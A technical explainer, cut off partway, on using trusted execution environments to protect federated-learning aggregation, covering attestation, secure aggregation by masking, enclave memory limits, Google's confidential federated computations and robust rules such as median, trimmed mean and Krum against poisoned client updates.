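# Trusted execution environments in federated learning: defending aggregation against malicious clients and side-channel attacks

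## What is federated aggregation, and what does an enclave protect?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Google has since used the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for the "Hey Siri" voice trigger, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

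Leaving the data with the participants creates two trust problems. The server's operator cannot see the data behind a model update, so a dishonest participant can send a harmful one. Participants cannot see what happens to their updates on the server, and those updates can reveal a lot about private data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that runs code shielded from the rest of the machine. It directly addresses the participants' concern about the server, but it is harder to say how much it helps against dishonest participants.

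### One round of training

A client is a participant, such as a phone or a hospital, that trains on its own data. An update is what a client sends to the server in one round. The server starts a round by picking from the clients currently eligible; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current global model and a training program, run the program on their local data, and send their updates. The server then combines the updates, a step called aggregation, and applies the result to the global model before the next round begins.

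Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round as typical for federated learning on phones, with 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A federation of organisations usually has 2 to 100 clients, and most of them take part in every round.

The standard aggregation method is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan and colleagues. Each client takes several training steps before reporting, and the server computes a weighted average of the resulting models:

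$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ stands for the model parameters that client $k$ returns after training from the current global model $w_t$. The number $n_k$ is how many training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total over the clients being averaged. A real model has thousands to billions of parameters, but the rule treats each one separately, so one is enough to show it. Suppose the parameter currently stands at 1.00 and three clients report:

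| Client | Training examples | Weight | Parameter after local training | Weight × parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.66 |

The last column adds up to 1.05, the new global value. Clients can also send only the difference between their model and the old one, which often saves bandwidth. Here the differences are +0.20, −0.10 and +0.10, and their weighted average is +0.05. Adding that to the old value gives 1.05 again.

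How well averaging neural networks works can depend on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair. When the two models started from different random parameters, the average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full dataset than either model. FedAvg relies on this result, since every client in a round starts from the same global model. It cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a method in which clients report after every step.

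Updates also reveal something about the data that produced them. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple model that works on word counts, the non-zero entries of the update can show exactly which words someone typed. Secure aggregation methods reveal the combined update but not the individual ones. Some are cryptographic. For example, clients can add random masks that cancel out in the sum. In the alternative this report covers, clients encrypt their updates for a protected program on the server, which decrypts them, combines them and releases only the result.

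### Poisoned updates, stale updates and honest disagreement

A plain average has no protection against a client that sends a false update. If client A in the example returns 11.00 instead of 1.20, the global value rises from 1.05 to 2.03, although A holds only a tenth of the data. A client may also be able to misstate its weight. *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, describes a general scheme in which the client itself reports the size of its dataset along with the update.

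A poisoned update is one that a client makes to damage the global model or to plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in it. Testing tends to reveal damage to overall accuracy, but a backdoor is harder to notice because it affects only a few inputs. Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and remains accurate on everything else. This model would score well on a test set with hardly any green cars. They also point out that the two aims overlap. For example, an attacker might degrade the model for everyone except one small group of clients.

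A malicious client can alter its training data and then train exactly as instructed, which is called data poisoning. It can also ignore the prescribed training and construct the update directly. This is update poisoning, and it gives the attacker much finer control. Hardware that can prove a client ran the prescribed training program leaves little room for a fabricated update, but it doesn't prevent the client from running that program on bad data.

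How much harm one malicious client can do depends on how often it takes part in training. A hospital in a federation of ten can take part in every round and adjust what it sends as the model develops, while a phone among millions may never be selected twice.

A stale update is one that a client computed from an earlier global model. The cause is often innocent, such as a slow connection, but someone can also replay an old update on purpose. Many servers drop updates that arrive after enough clients have reported, while asynchronous systems apply each update as it arrives and so accept some staleness by design. In the example, client A's change of +0.20 made sense when the global value was 1.00. If the value has since risen to 1.20, the value that best fits A's data, the same +0.20 pushes it too far. The update itself doesn't look forged, because it was genuine when A made it.

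Honest clients mostly do not agree with one another, which makes it harder to tell bad updates from good ones. They differ because their data is non-IID. Data is IID, or "independent and identically distributed", across clients when each client's data looks like a random draw from a common pool. McMahan and colleagues explain the difference using the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Here $f(w)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on all the data, and $F_k(w)$ is its average loss on client $k$'s data. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, $F_k(w)$ would equal $f(w)$ in expectation. In the non-IID setting, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

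*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), another survey, distinguishes three ways clients' data can differ: in labels, features and quantity. One hospital may see mostly one disease, another may use a different scanner, and a third may have ten times as many patients. Client B, the only one in the example to push the parameter down, could be an attacker or a children's hospital among general ones. According to the survey, this variety makes poisoning easier. The variety also weakens robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of extreme or suspicious updates.

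### How a trusted execution environment works

An enclave is the protected program and its memory inside a TEE. The rest of the machine is the host, which includes the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and anyone with administrator rights. On an ordinary computer, the host can read and change any program's memory, and a TEE is meant to prevent it from doing this to the enclave.

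*A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains that Intel's SGX keeps enclave memory in a reserved region that outside programs cannot access. AMD's technology encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with a key in hardware registers that software cannot read directly, so a hypervisor that reads that memory gets only ciphertext. Encryption alone does not stop the host from overwriting a page with junk, or from saving its encrypted contents and putting them back later.

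AMD (2020), in the white paper on its SEV-SNP processors, requires that a virtual machine reading one of its private pages get either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, the hardware keeps a table with an entry for every 4-kilobyte page that virtual machines may use. Each entry records who owns the page, and only the owner may write to the page.

A program inside the enclave works on decrypted data at close to the processor's normal speed, which is the main practical advantage of enclaves over cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data. Messages entering and leaving the enclave still pass through the host, so they must be encrypted separately.

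A client that is about to send an update needs to know that there is a real enclave at the other end and that it runs the agreed program. Remote attestation provides a signed hardware report on this. Rizzini and colleagues write it as two formulas:

$$m = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{config} \,\|\, \text{init}), \qquad q = \text{Sign}(sk_{\text{TEE}},\; m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, ud)$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the double bars mean that the items are joined together. The fingerprint $m$ of the enclave's code, configuration and initial state is its measurement. If the operator changes one line of the aggregation code, $m$ changes as well. The report $q$ is a signature, made with the TEE's secret key $sk_{\text{TEE}}$, over the measurement, a nonce and some optional data $ud$. In a federated system the exchange might run like this:

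1. The client picks a nonce, a fresh random value, and sends it to the server.
2. The enclave generates a pair of encryption keys and requests a report that includes the nonce and its public key.
3. The client checks the signature, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and confirms that the nonce is its own.
4. The client encrypts its update so that only the holder of the matching secret key, the enclave, can open it.

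Without the nonce, a host could answer with a report it had recorded months ago. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues observe in *RFC 9334*, an internet standards body's description of how attestation systems fit together, that many TEEs cannot rely on timestamps because their only clock is outside the protected area. A matching nonce shows that the signature is newer than the request, but the device may have collected the signed facts long before. An enclave's measurement dates from the moment it started, so a fresh report can describe code that loaded weeks ago, and the measurement gives no information about what the enclave has processed since.

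The whole scheme depends on the secrecy of the signing key, because anyone who extracts it can forge reports.

An enclave's secrets also need to survive restarts. Sealing lets the enclave encrypt them with a key that the processor derives from its own hardware and ties to that enclave's identity, then store the result on the ordinary disk. The host cannot read the sealed file, but it can delete it or supply an older copy when the enclave restarts, which is called a rollback.

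### Process enclaves, protected virtual machines and TrustZone

TEEs differ in how much software they protect. Intel SGX protects a single process (one running program). This keeps the amount of trusted code small, but the program cannot use the operating system in the normal way, and developers often have to rework it. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing machine-learning software can move over with little change. However, the protected boundary then contains a whole operating system and any bugs it has.

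Arm TrustZone, which is used in phones, divides a device into a normal world and a trusted world. This makes it a candidate for the client's side of federated learning, though the trusted world has limited space. SecureFL, a system surveyed by Rizzini and colleagues, aggregates in an SGX enclave on the server and uses TrustZone on the clients, where only the training of the model's last layers fits in the trusted world.

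Older accounts, such as Avent and colleagues (2019), describe enclaves as having little memory and running only on the main processor, without access to the graphics chips that do most machine-learning work. The restriction to the main processor has since eased. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's H100 graphics chips, which can join a protected virtual machine in a single TEE, with an encrypted link between the two.

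### What the hardware promises, and against whom

People often call an enclave "secure" without saying in what respect. Four properties are worth keeping apart:

- Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the updates or the enclave's working memory.
- Integrity means that they cannot change the code or data while it runs.
- Freshness means that the enclave works with current data, not with a genuine but outdated copy.
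- Availability means that the enclave actually gets to run and to receive its messages.

A TEE promises the first two. Confidentiality has a major limitation, because a computation's timing and memory access pattern can leak information even when the contents stay hidden. AMD leaves preventing such leaks largely to software developers.

SEV-SNP is designed to stop the host from restoring old contents to the memory of a running virtual machine, but it does not cover sealed files or network messages, so designers have to add their own freshness checks for those. Rizzini and colleagues, for instance, want the evidence that accompanies an update to include both the round and the global model the update started from, so that reuse in a later round can be detected.

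An enclave does not protect availability. A hypervisor can always prevent a virtual machine from running, and AMD excludes this from its threat model, the list of attacks that a design is meant to resist.

The protection these guarantees provide depends on the attacker. The table assumes that aggregation runs in an enclave on the server and that clients check its attestation before sending anything.

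| Adversary | What it controls | What the enclave prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Its own device, data and update | Reading other clients' updates; changing how the server combines them | Sending a poisoned or stale update |
| Curious server operator | Sees everything that reaches the host, but follows the protocol | Reading individual updates | Learning from the combined result, or from timing and memory accesses |
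| Malicious operator in control of the host | Operating system, hypervisor, disk and network | Reading or altering enclave memory; swapping the aggregation code unnoticed | Dropping or delaying updates, supplying old sealed files, refusing to run the enclave |
| Someone with physical access | The machine itself, including its memory chips | With memory encryption, reading data from chips taken out of the machine | Interfering with the memory connection while the machine runs |

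The difference between a curious and a malicious operator affects hardware design. AMD built the earlier generations of its technology for a hypervisor it called "benign but vulnerable". SEV-SNP was the first generation to assume a hypervisor that actively attacks its guests.

Manufacturers tend to exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. Researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham reported a way for a privileged attacker with physical access to the motherboard to undermine both confidentiality and integrity on SEV-SNP machines. AMD responded with a bulletin, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, in which it announced no fix, saying that the attack lies outside its published threat model. This exclusion is a problem for a hospital renting machines in someone else's data centre, since the party it wants protection from may have physical access to them.

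More than one row of the table can apply at once. A server operator can register its own clients or collude with some of the real ones. Guo and colleagues allow for this by assuming that any group of participants may collude. They also assume that attackers can read protected memory through leaks, but they exclude advanced physical attacks and denial of service.

### Honest code, dishonest input

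The most important limit, shown in the first row of the table, is that attestation identifies the code in an enclave but doesn't show whether the input to that code is honest.

Avent and colleagues stress that attestation typically proves only that a particular binary is running, which it identifies by a number called a measurement. Someone still has to show that the binary does what its operator promised, for instance by publishing the source code and a build process that anyone can repeat to get the same measurement.

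Suppose the operator has done all that, and the three clients from the earlier example have each checked the report. Client A then sends 11.00. The enclave computes 0.1 × 11.00 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 1.10 and returns 2.03. The signature is valid, the measurement matches and the arithmetic is correct, but the model is worse than before. Encryption also helps client A slightly, because nobody outside the enclave can inspect the individual updates and notice that 11.00 is unusual. Any check on the updates has to be part of the attested program.

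Running the clients' training in enclaves as well stops client A from making up a number, provided its hardware is not compromised, because the update has to come from the agreed training program. But client A can still give that program mislabelled data. Rizzini and colleagues state that poisoning remains possible even when a client has formally committed to its bad samples and trained on them exactly as the rules require.

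A report made at start-up also does not cover what happens later. Guo and colleagues give the example of a client that skips the agreed data-cleaning step in one round, which such a report would be unlikely to reveal. Their system signs a record of every processing step to catch such deviations, but they do not claim to detect a dataset poisoned before training began.

Verifying the computation is much easier than verifying its inputs, and existing systems reflect this. Rizzini and colleagues compared thirteen designs for verifiable federated learning, some built on TEEs and others on cryptographic proofs. By their count, ten provide evidence that the server combined the updates correctly, and two tie a client's update to a dataset the client committed to beforehand. Such a commitment prevents the client from swapping its data during training, but doesn't show that the original labels were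 correct.

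## How does a server combine updates inside an enclave?

Moving aggregation into an enclave leaves most of a training round unchanged, except that the host now handles the updates in encrypted form and only the attested aggregation program can decrypt them.

### From attestation to the new model

A typical round goes like this:

1. The operator starts the enclave, and each client checks its attestation report before sending anything.
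2. The client and the enclave agree on a secret key. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the usual method, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a public value computed from it. Each side then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same key. The host forwards the public values but cannot work out the key from them.
3. The client trains, encrypts its update with the key and sends it to the host.
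4. The enclave takes the encrypted update from the host, confirms that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it.
5. The enclave combines the updates by the rule in its program, such as a weighted average.
6. The enclave releases the new global model and deletes the individual updates.

The key exchange has to be tied to the attestation report. Otherwise the host could send the client its own public value, agree on a key and read whatever the client sends. *OLIVE* (2022), a study of leaks from this kind of aggregation on Intel's SGX, describes attestation and key exchange as parts of one protocol. The client and enclave then encrypt their messages with a cipher such as AES-GCM, which also detects tampering.

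Attestation here verifies which program the client is communicating with, but it gives the enclave no information about the client. If only registered hospitals may take part, they have to prove their identity separately, for instance by signing their messages.

The enclave's program, not its hardware, must ensure that only a combined result leaves the enclave. If the program published a new model after only one client had reported, it would reveal that client's update, so it must require a minimum number of clients per round.

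### Masking as the alternative

The main cryptographic alternative hides updates without any special hardware. In SecAgg, which *FastSecAgg* (2020) describes as the first secure aggregation protocol for federated learning, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The three clients from the earlier example had weighted changes of +0.02, −0.03 and +0.06. Suppose A and B share the mask 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 3:

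| Client | Weighted change | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | +5, +2 | 7.02 |
| B | −0.03 | −5, +3 | −2.03 |
| C | +0.06 | −2, −3 | −4.94 |

The received values add up to 0.05, the correct combined change, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, which makes a masked value look random.

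Masks no longer cancel fully when a client drops out. If C loses its connection after the clients have agreed on masks, the server is left with 7.02 − 2.03 = 4.99, when the true sum for A and B is −0.01. The extra 5 comes from the masks that C should have cancelled. To allow for dropouts, clients give one another shares of their secret keys in advance, and the remaining clients send the server enough shares to rebuild the missing masks. An enclave doesn't need this step because it averages only the clients that reported, which here gives 0.975 for A and B.

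The repair work takes time. *LightSecAgg* (2021) notes that the server's computation dominates SecAgg's total running time. *SASH* (2021) measured its own masking scheme's advantage over SecAgg, which grew with the share of clients that dropped out and reached a factor of 20 at 30%. The number of pairs also adds work, since 1,000 clients form 499,500 of them. Newer protocols are much more efficient than SecAgg, so comparing enclaves with SecAgg alone makes masking look worse than it now is.

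For defence against malicious clients, the more serious problem is that masking hides bad updates as well as good ones. If client A returns 11.00 instead of 1.20, its weighted change becomes +1.00 and the server receives 8.00 instead of 7.02. The server can't tell from either number whether an update was malicious. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues) notes that SecAgg was designed for linear aggregation, meaning sums, while many robust aggregation rules are non-linear. It mentions two partial workarounds. Clients can attach a cryptographic proof that their hidden update lies within set bounds, or the server can approximate one kind of median through several rounds of secure sums. *PRoVeFL* (2026) combined robust rules with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted values. Its check that aggregation was correct assumes at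 least one honest server.

An enclave can decrypt the updates and run any of these rules on them with ordinary code. But it then holds every update in readable form, so an attacker who breaks the enclave gets all of them. Masking avoids this weakness because no single machine ever holds all the unmasked updates.

Neither a masking scheme nor an enclave that releases exact averages protects a client whose fellow participants are fake. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator who includes one real client in a sum and simulates all the others with zeros, so the sum is exactly the real client's contribution. Requiring a minimum number of clients does not stop this Sybil attack. The paper proposes adding random noise inside the enclave, using a program that clients can check.

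### SEAR and the limits of enclave memory

*SEAR* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses an SGX enclave to keep updates confidential and resist Byzantine clients, which may send arbitrary data through malice or malfunction. Existing secure aggregation offered only confidentiality. SEAR decrypts the updates inside the enclave and applies a robust aggregation rule to them there. It has two data storage modes for running aggregation algorithms efficiently in SGX's limited memory, and it uses sampling to reduce the computation needed to detect faulty updates.

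In tests on a local network, SEAR aggregated 4 to 6 times faster than an earlier practical secure aggregation framework, while also handling Byzantine clients. Part of that gain comes from requiring users to trust Intel's hardware. The gap would probably be wider for phones with slow, unreliable connections, because masking protocols need several exchanges with each client. *Voltran* (2024), a later system, criticises SEAR for ignoring the single point of failure on the SGX server, since training stops if that machine does.

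SEAR had very little enclave memory to work with. *OLIVE* puts the memory available to an SGX enclave at about 96 MB on most machines of the time. An update for a model with 10 million parameters, at 4 bytes each, takes 40 MB, so only two updates fit in the enclave at once.

The enclave can compute a mean within this limit for any number of clients, because it needs to keep only a running sum. In the example, it adds A's weighted value of 0.12, then B's 0.27, then C's 0.66, so the total goes from 0.12 to 0.39 to 1.05. It can delete each update after adding it. The total and one incoming update take 80 MB, or less if the enclave decrypts the update in pieces.

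Some robust rules use a median, which requires every client's value. For example, the median of 1.20, 0.90 and 1.10 is 1.10, which can't be computed from a running sum. Updates from 100 clients take up 4 GB, about 42 times the enclave's available memory. SGX can encrypt data, move it to ordinary memory and bring it back later, but doing this constantly slows the program down.

Processing the model in slices works better. A slice containing the same 200,000 parameters from each of 100 clients takes 80 MB, and 50 such slices cover the whole model. The enclave must be able to fetch one slice from every client without decrypting the rest. For a rule that examines each update as a whole, reading one client's data from start to finish is more suitable. The best storage layout therefore depends on the aggregation rule, so a system has good reason to offer more than one layout. In Meta's Papaya,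 clients instead supply encrypted random seeds for the noise that hides their updates.

Server memory is much less of an obstacle today. In *A Performance Analysis for Confidential Federated Learning*, Casella, Colonnelli and colleagues (2024) ran 16 GB SGX enclaves on servers with third-generation Xeon processors, enough for about 400 of the 40 MB updates. But models have grown too. An update for a billion-parameter model takes 4 GB, so four would fill such an enclave. Clients' devices remain more constrained than servers. *Marshaled Learning*, presented in 2026, splits a large network among clients because common TEEs still cannot hold all of it for training.

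### Handing the comparisons to graphics chips

Extra memory does not reduce computation. Some robust rules, such as Krum, compare every update with every other one, and 100 clients form 4,950 pairs. For a model with 10 million parameters, that means about 50 billion subtractions per round. Graphics chips (GPUs) suit this work, but in 2021 they were outside the enclave, where the host could read their data.

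Hashemi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML*, found a way to use GPUs without showing them the updates. The enclave generates a random noise vector $R_i$ for each client's update $g_i$. It sends $g_i + R_i$ to one GPU and $g_i - R_i$ to another. Each GPU computes the squared distance between every pair of noisy updates and returns the results to the enclave, which adds them:

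$$\|(g_i + R_i) - (g_j + R_j)\|^2 + \|(g_i - R_i) - (g_j - R_j)\|^2 = 2\|g_i - g_j\|^2 + 2\|R_i - R_j\|^2$$

When the squares are expanded, the terms that mix updates with noise cancel because they have opposite signs. The enclave generates the noise so that $\|R_i - R_j\|^2$ is the same constant $C$ for every pair. All the distances are then too large by the same amount, so their order doesn't change, and the enclave needs only that order to find outliers.

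For example, suppose clients A and B have changes of +0.20 and −0.10, with noise values 3 and 5. The first GPU receives 3.20 and 4.90 and returns 2.89. The second receives −2.80 and −5.10 and returns 5.29. The two results add up to 8.18, which is twice the true squared distance of 0.09 plus twice the constant 4.

The enclave adds up the distances from each client's update to its nearest neighbours, then averages the updates with the lowest totals. The underlying guarantee requires at least $2f + 3$ clients if $f$ of them are Byzantine.

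Hashemi and colleagues tested the system with 64 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, using an SGX machine and two consumer GPUs. They report that it ran more than 6 times faster than outlier detection done entirely in the enclave. Encoding and encrypting the updates on the CPU became the main overhead. Training on the clients' devices still took most of each round, so the round as a whole sped up by much less than a factor of 6.

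The privacy guarantee depends on the two GPUs not pooling their data, because adding the two noisy copies of an update cancels the noise and gives exactly twice the update. Assuming that they do not pool data is a strong assumption when both GPUs sit in one server, as they did in the test. The design also assumes that the host follows the protocol. A dishonest host could return false distances and so influence which updates the enclave keeps. GPUs that can join a TEE themselves, such as the NVIDIA H100, now offer a more direct solution.

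### What the protection costs on newer servers

Casella and colleagues measured the overhead of running an entire federation in enclaves, with one server and three clients on separate machines. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the smaller MobileNetV3-Small, for 100 rounds. To avoid rewriting the software for SGX, they used Gramine, a library that supplies operating-system functions inside the enclave. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, repeated the tests on Intel TDX virtual machines. Times are in hours and minutes, and TLS is the standard encryption for network connections:

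| Hardware and model | No protection | TEE | TEE and TLS | Total slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2:01 | 3:36 | 3:53 | 1.9× |
| TDX, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 1:10 | 1:18 | 1:26 | 1.2× |
| SGX, MobileNetV3-Small on MNIST | 1:40 | 2:43 | 2:53 | 1.7× |
| TDX, MobileNetV3-Small on MNIST | 0:53 | 1:16 | 1:18 | 1.5× |

The TDX servers had newer processors, so only the relative slowdowns are comparable. Casella also fitted a simple model in which each protection adds a fixed fraction of the unprotected running time. TDX added about 13% for ResNet-18 and 25% for MobileNetV3-Small, and TLS another 7 to 8%.

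Much of the slowdown on SGX came from Gramine. Running ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through Gramine took 3:33 without an enclave, only three minutes less than with one. The number of threads also mattered. The software started eight threads per processor core, and each tried to reserve 64 MB. An 80-core server would therefore need about 41 GB, but the enclave had only 16 GB. Casella and colleagues got the best results with 40 threads.

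These figures mostly measure training, because the clients ran in enclaves too and the server had only three updates to average. They are weak evidence of how a server enclave would perform with thousands of clients. TDX has lower overhead but, like any protected virtual machine, a larger trusted area, which according to Casella includes the machine's administrators.

### Google's confidential federated computations

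Google has put enclave processing into use across millions of phones. In the basic protocol, the client has to attest the enclave that will process its update, so that enclave must already be running. This is awkward when phones come and go and the work needs many enclaves. Eichner and colleagues solved the problem with a ledger, a long-lived service in an enclave of its own that holds the decryption keys. Their design works as follows:

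1. The phone downloads a task, the ledger's attestation report and public key, and an access policy. The policy lists every program that may process the upload, along with its privacy settings and how often it may use the data.
2. The phone checks the report and the policy, and computes its result. It encrypts the result so that only the ledger can unlock it, binds it to the policy and uploads it to ordinary storage.
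3. Later, perhaps when the phone is offline, Google starts enclaves to process the uploads. Each one attests itself to the ledger and requests keys.
4. The ledger compares the program and its settings with the policy, checks that the policy still allows another use, records the use and releases the key.
5. The enclaves encrypt any intermediate results. Only the last step releases something readable, after adding noise.

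The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one device's data can affect the published result. This limit is usually stated using a number, ε. Roughly, adding or removing one device changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

Noise protects people only if the operator cannot keep repeating the computation, because the average of many noisy answers approximates the exact one. The ledger therefore counts uses. It keeps the count and the keys together in memory, so restarting the ledger to erase the count also destroys the keys and makes the uploads unreadable.

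A crash would have the same effect, so Google runs several copies of the ledger and keeps them consistent with the established Raft protocol (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). Phones also check that the ledger's program and the access policy appear in Rekor, a public log that reveals any attempt to alter or remove entries. Outsiders can use the log to find every program that might process phones' data, and can rebuild those programs from the published source code.

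The first use Van Overveldt and Ramage described was finding new words for Gboard. The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The previous method, in which phones added noise before uploading, took weeks. Against a server that looked at individual uploads, it guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day, which means a device's data could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 22,000. The new system guarantees ε = ln 3 per device per week, which limits that factor to 3 as long as the enclaves remain secure.

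*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to text. A language model inside an enclave sorts or summarises each upload separately, and only noisy totals across many uploads leave the enclave. Google has used this kind of enclave-based analytics in Pixel Recorder, its voice-recording app.

By September 2026, Google was also training Gboard's language models this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and enclaves on the server do the training. This stretches the original idea of federated learning because the data leaves the phone, though only programs named in the access policy can decrypt it.

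Dropouts matter much less here because a phone only has to complete one upload. For a Japanese model, the old system ran for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

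Having all the data at the start also allows better scheduling. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system used some phones' data up to eight times, while the new one used each phone's data at most three times and spaced the uses further apart. With less reuse, the system needs less noise for the same privacy. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best new model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. It used a third of the privacy budget and trained in three weeks instead of two months.

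A long training run must be able to restart after a failure without releasing the same results twice. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that publishes a model every 10 rounds and saves its encrypted state after every round. If it fails during round 206, a new enclave may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it could then publish the round-200 model again with different noise. The key management service, as Google now calls the ledger, uses the record it keeps to enforce this limit.

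Because the enclave computes the updates itself, a malicious client can only tamper with the training data it uploads. Differential privacy caps each device's contribution, which limits the damage a dishonest device can do but doesn't identify it.

So far, Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need GPUs in the worker enclaves and faster communication between machines. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. Eichner and colleagues say the first version does not aim to protect against physical attacks, side channels or processor vulnerabilities.

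Google has begun to address that last gap by combining enclaves with cryptography. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a protocol in which each phone sends a single encrypted message and the server adds the messages up without decrypting them. The server does this in an enclave, but even someone who broke in would find no individual values there. Google developed the protocol with the team behind SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device safety features, to measure how well SafetyCore's classifiers work. The method shares masking's main limitation, because the enclave has no access to individual values and so cannot check them for poisoning.

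## Can an enclave tell a poisoned update from an honest one?

Ordinary code inside the enclave, usually a robust aggregation rule, has to check whether an update is honest, because the enclave's hardware cannot. The same code would give the same result on an unprotected server.

The enclave contributes privacy. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federated learning without a central server, points out that robust aggregation rules need one party that can see every update in a round. An attested enclave can be that party without showing the updates to the operator, and SEAR uses one this way. Whether a poisoned update gets through then depends on the rule and on how much the honest clients differ from one another.

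### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

If five clients report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one parameter, the mean is 10.84, far from any value they sent.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, here 1.1. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With $f = 1$, it drops 0.9 and 50, and the average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 is again 1.1.

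Krum selects one complete update, the one closest to its neighbours. If the operator expects at most $f$ malicious clients among $n$, each update $g_i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ stands for the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $g_i$. The lowest score wins. With five clients and $f = 1$, each score uses two neighbours:

| Value | Two nearest values | Score |
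|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1.2 and 1.1 | about 4,773 |

The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie, and either would be a sensible result. In a real model, Krum measures distance across all parameters at once and accepts or rejects each update as a whole, while the median can take different parameters from different clients. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

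The median and the trimmed mean need an honest majority, and Krum needs at least $2f + 3$ clients. For Krum and the trimmed mean, the operator also has to choose $f$ in advance. If the fourth client also sends 50 and the operator still trims only one value from each end, the trimmed mean rises to about 17.4, while the median stays at 1.1. *PoCQ* adds that none of these rules tracks clients' behaviour or excludes anyone, so a client whose update had no effect can try again in the next round.

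### Hiding inside the honest spread

With the four honest values unchanged, the median is 1.1 if the fifth client sends 1.2, 50 or a million, and 1.0 if it sends 0.9 or less. The client can therefore move the median anywhere between 1.0 and 1.1, but no further, and the trimmed mean has the same limits. Both rules limit a client's influence without detecting anything. A malicious client that sends 1.2 moves the result as far as one that sends 50, but it looks the same as the honest client that sent 1.2.

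A shift of this size hardly matters for one parameter in one round, but a model has millions of parameters, and a client that takes part in every round can keep pushing in the same direction. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes published attacks in which small, well-chosen changes from a few clients disrupt training and get past both Krum and the trimmed mean. Attacks designed to get past the defence are called adaptive poisoning. Some require knowledge of the honest updates, which an enclave keeps from other clients, but others work from what a malicious client already has.

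The cap loosens as the honest clients' values spread out. Suppose their data is non-IID and they report 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 2.0, which still average 1.05. The fifth client can now put the median anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4, a range eight times as wide as before.

Non-IID data also causes the opposite error. Suppose the fifth value is 3.0 and comes from an honest children's hospital. The five values average 1.44, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 1.1, as they were when the fifth value was a malicious 50. The hospital's patients therefore barely influence the model. A rule that uses only the numbers cannot determine why a value is unusual, and running the rule in an enclave adds no information.

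### Which honest hospitals lose out

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured both errors on medical data naturally split by institution. The data covered heart disease in four hospitals, breast cancer in six regions and skin lesions in six centres. Malkani compared eight aggregation rules over 54,214 training runs, with each institution attacking in turn.

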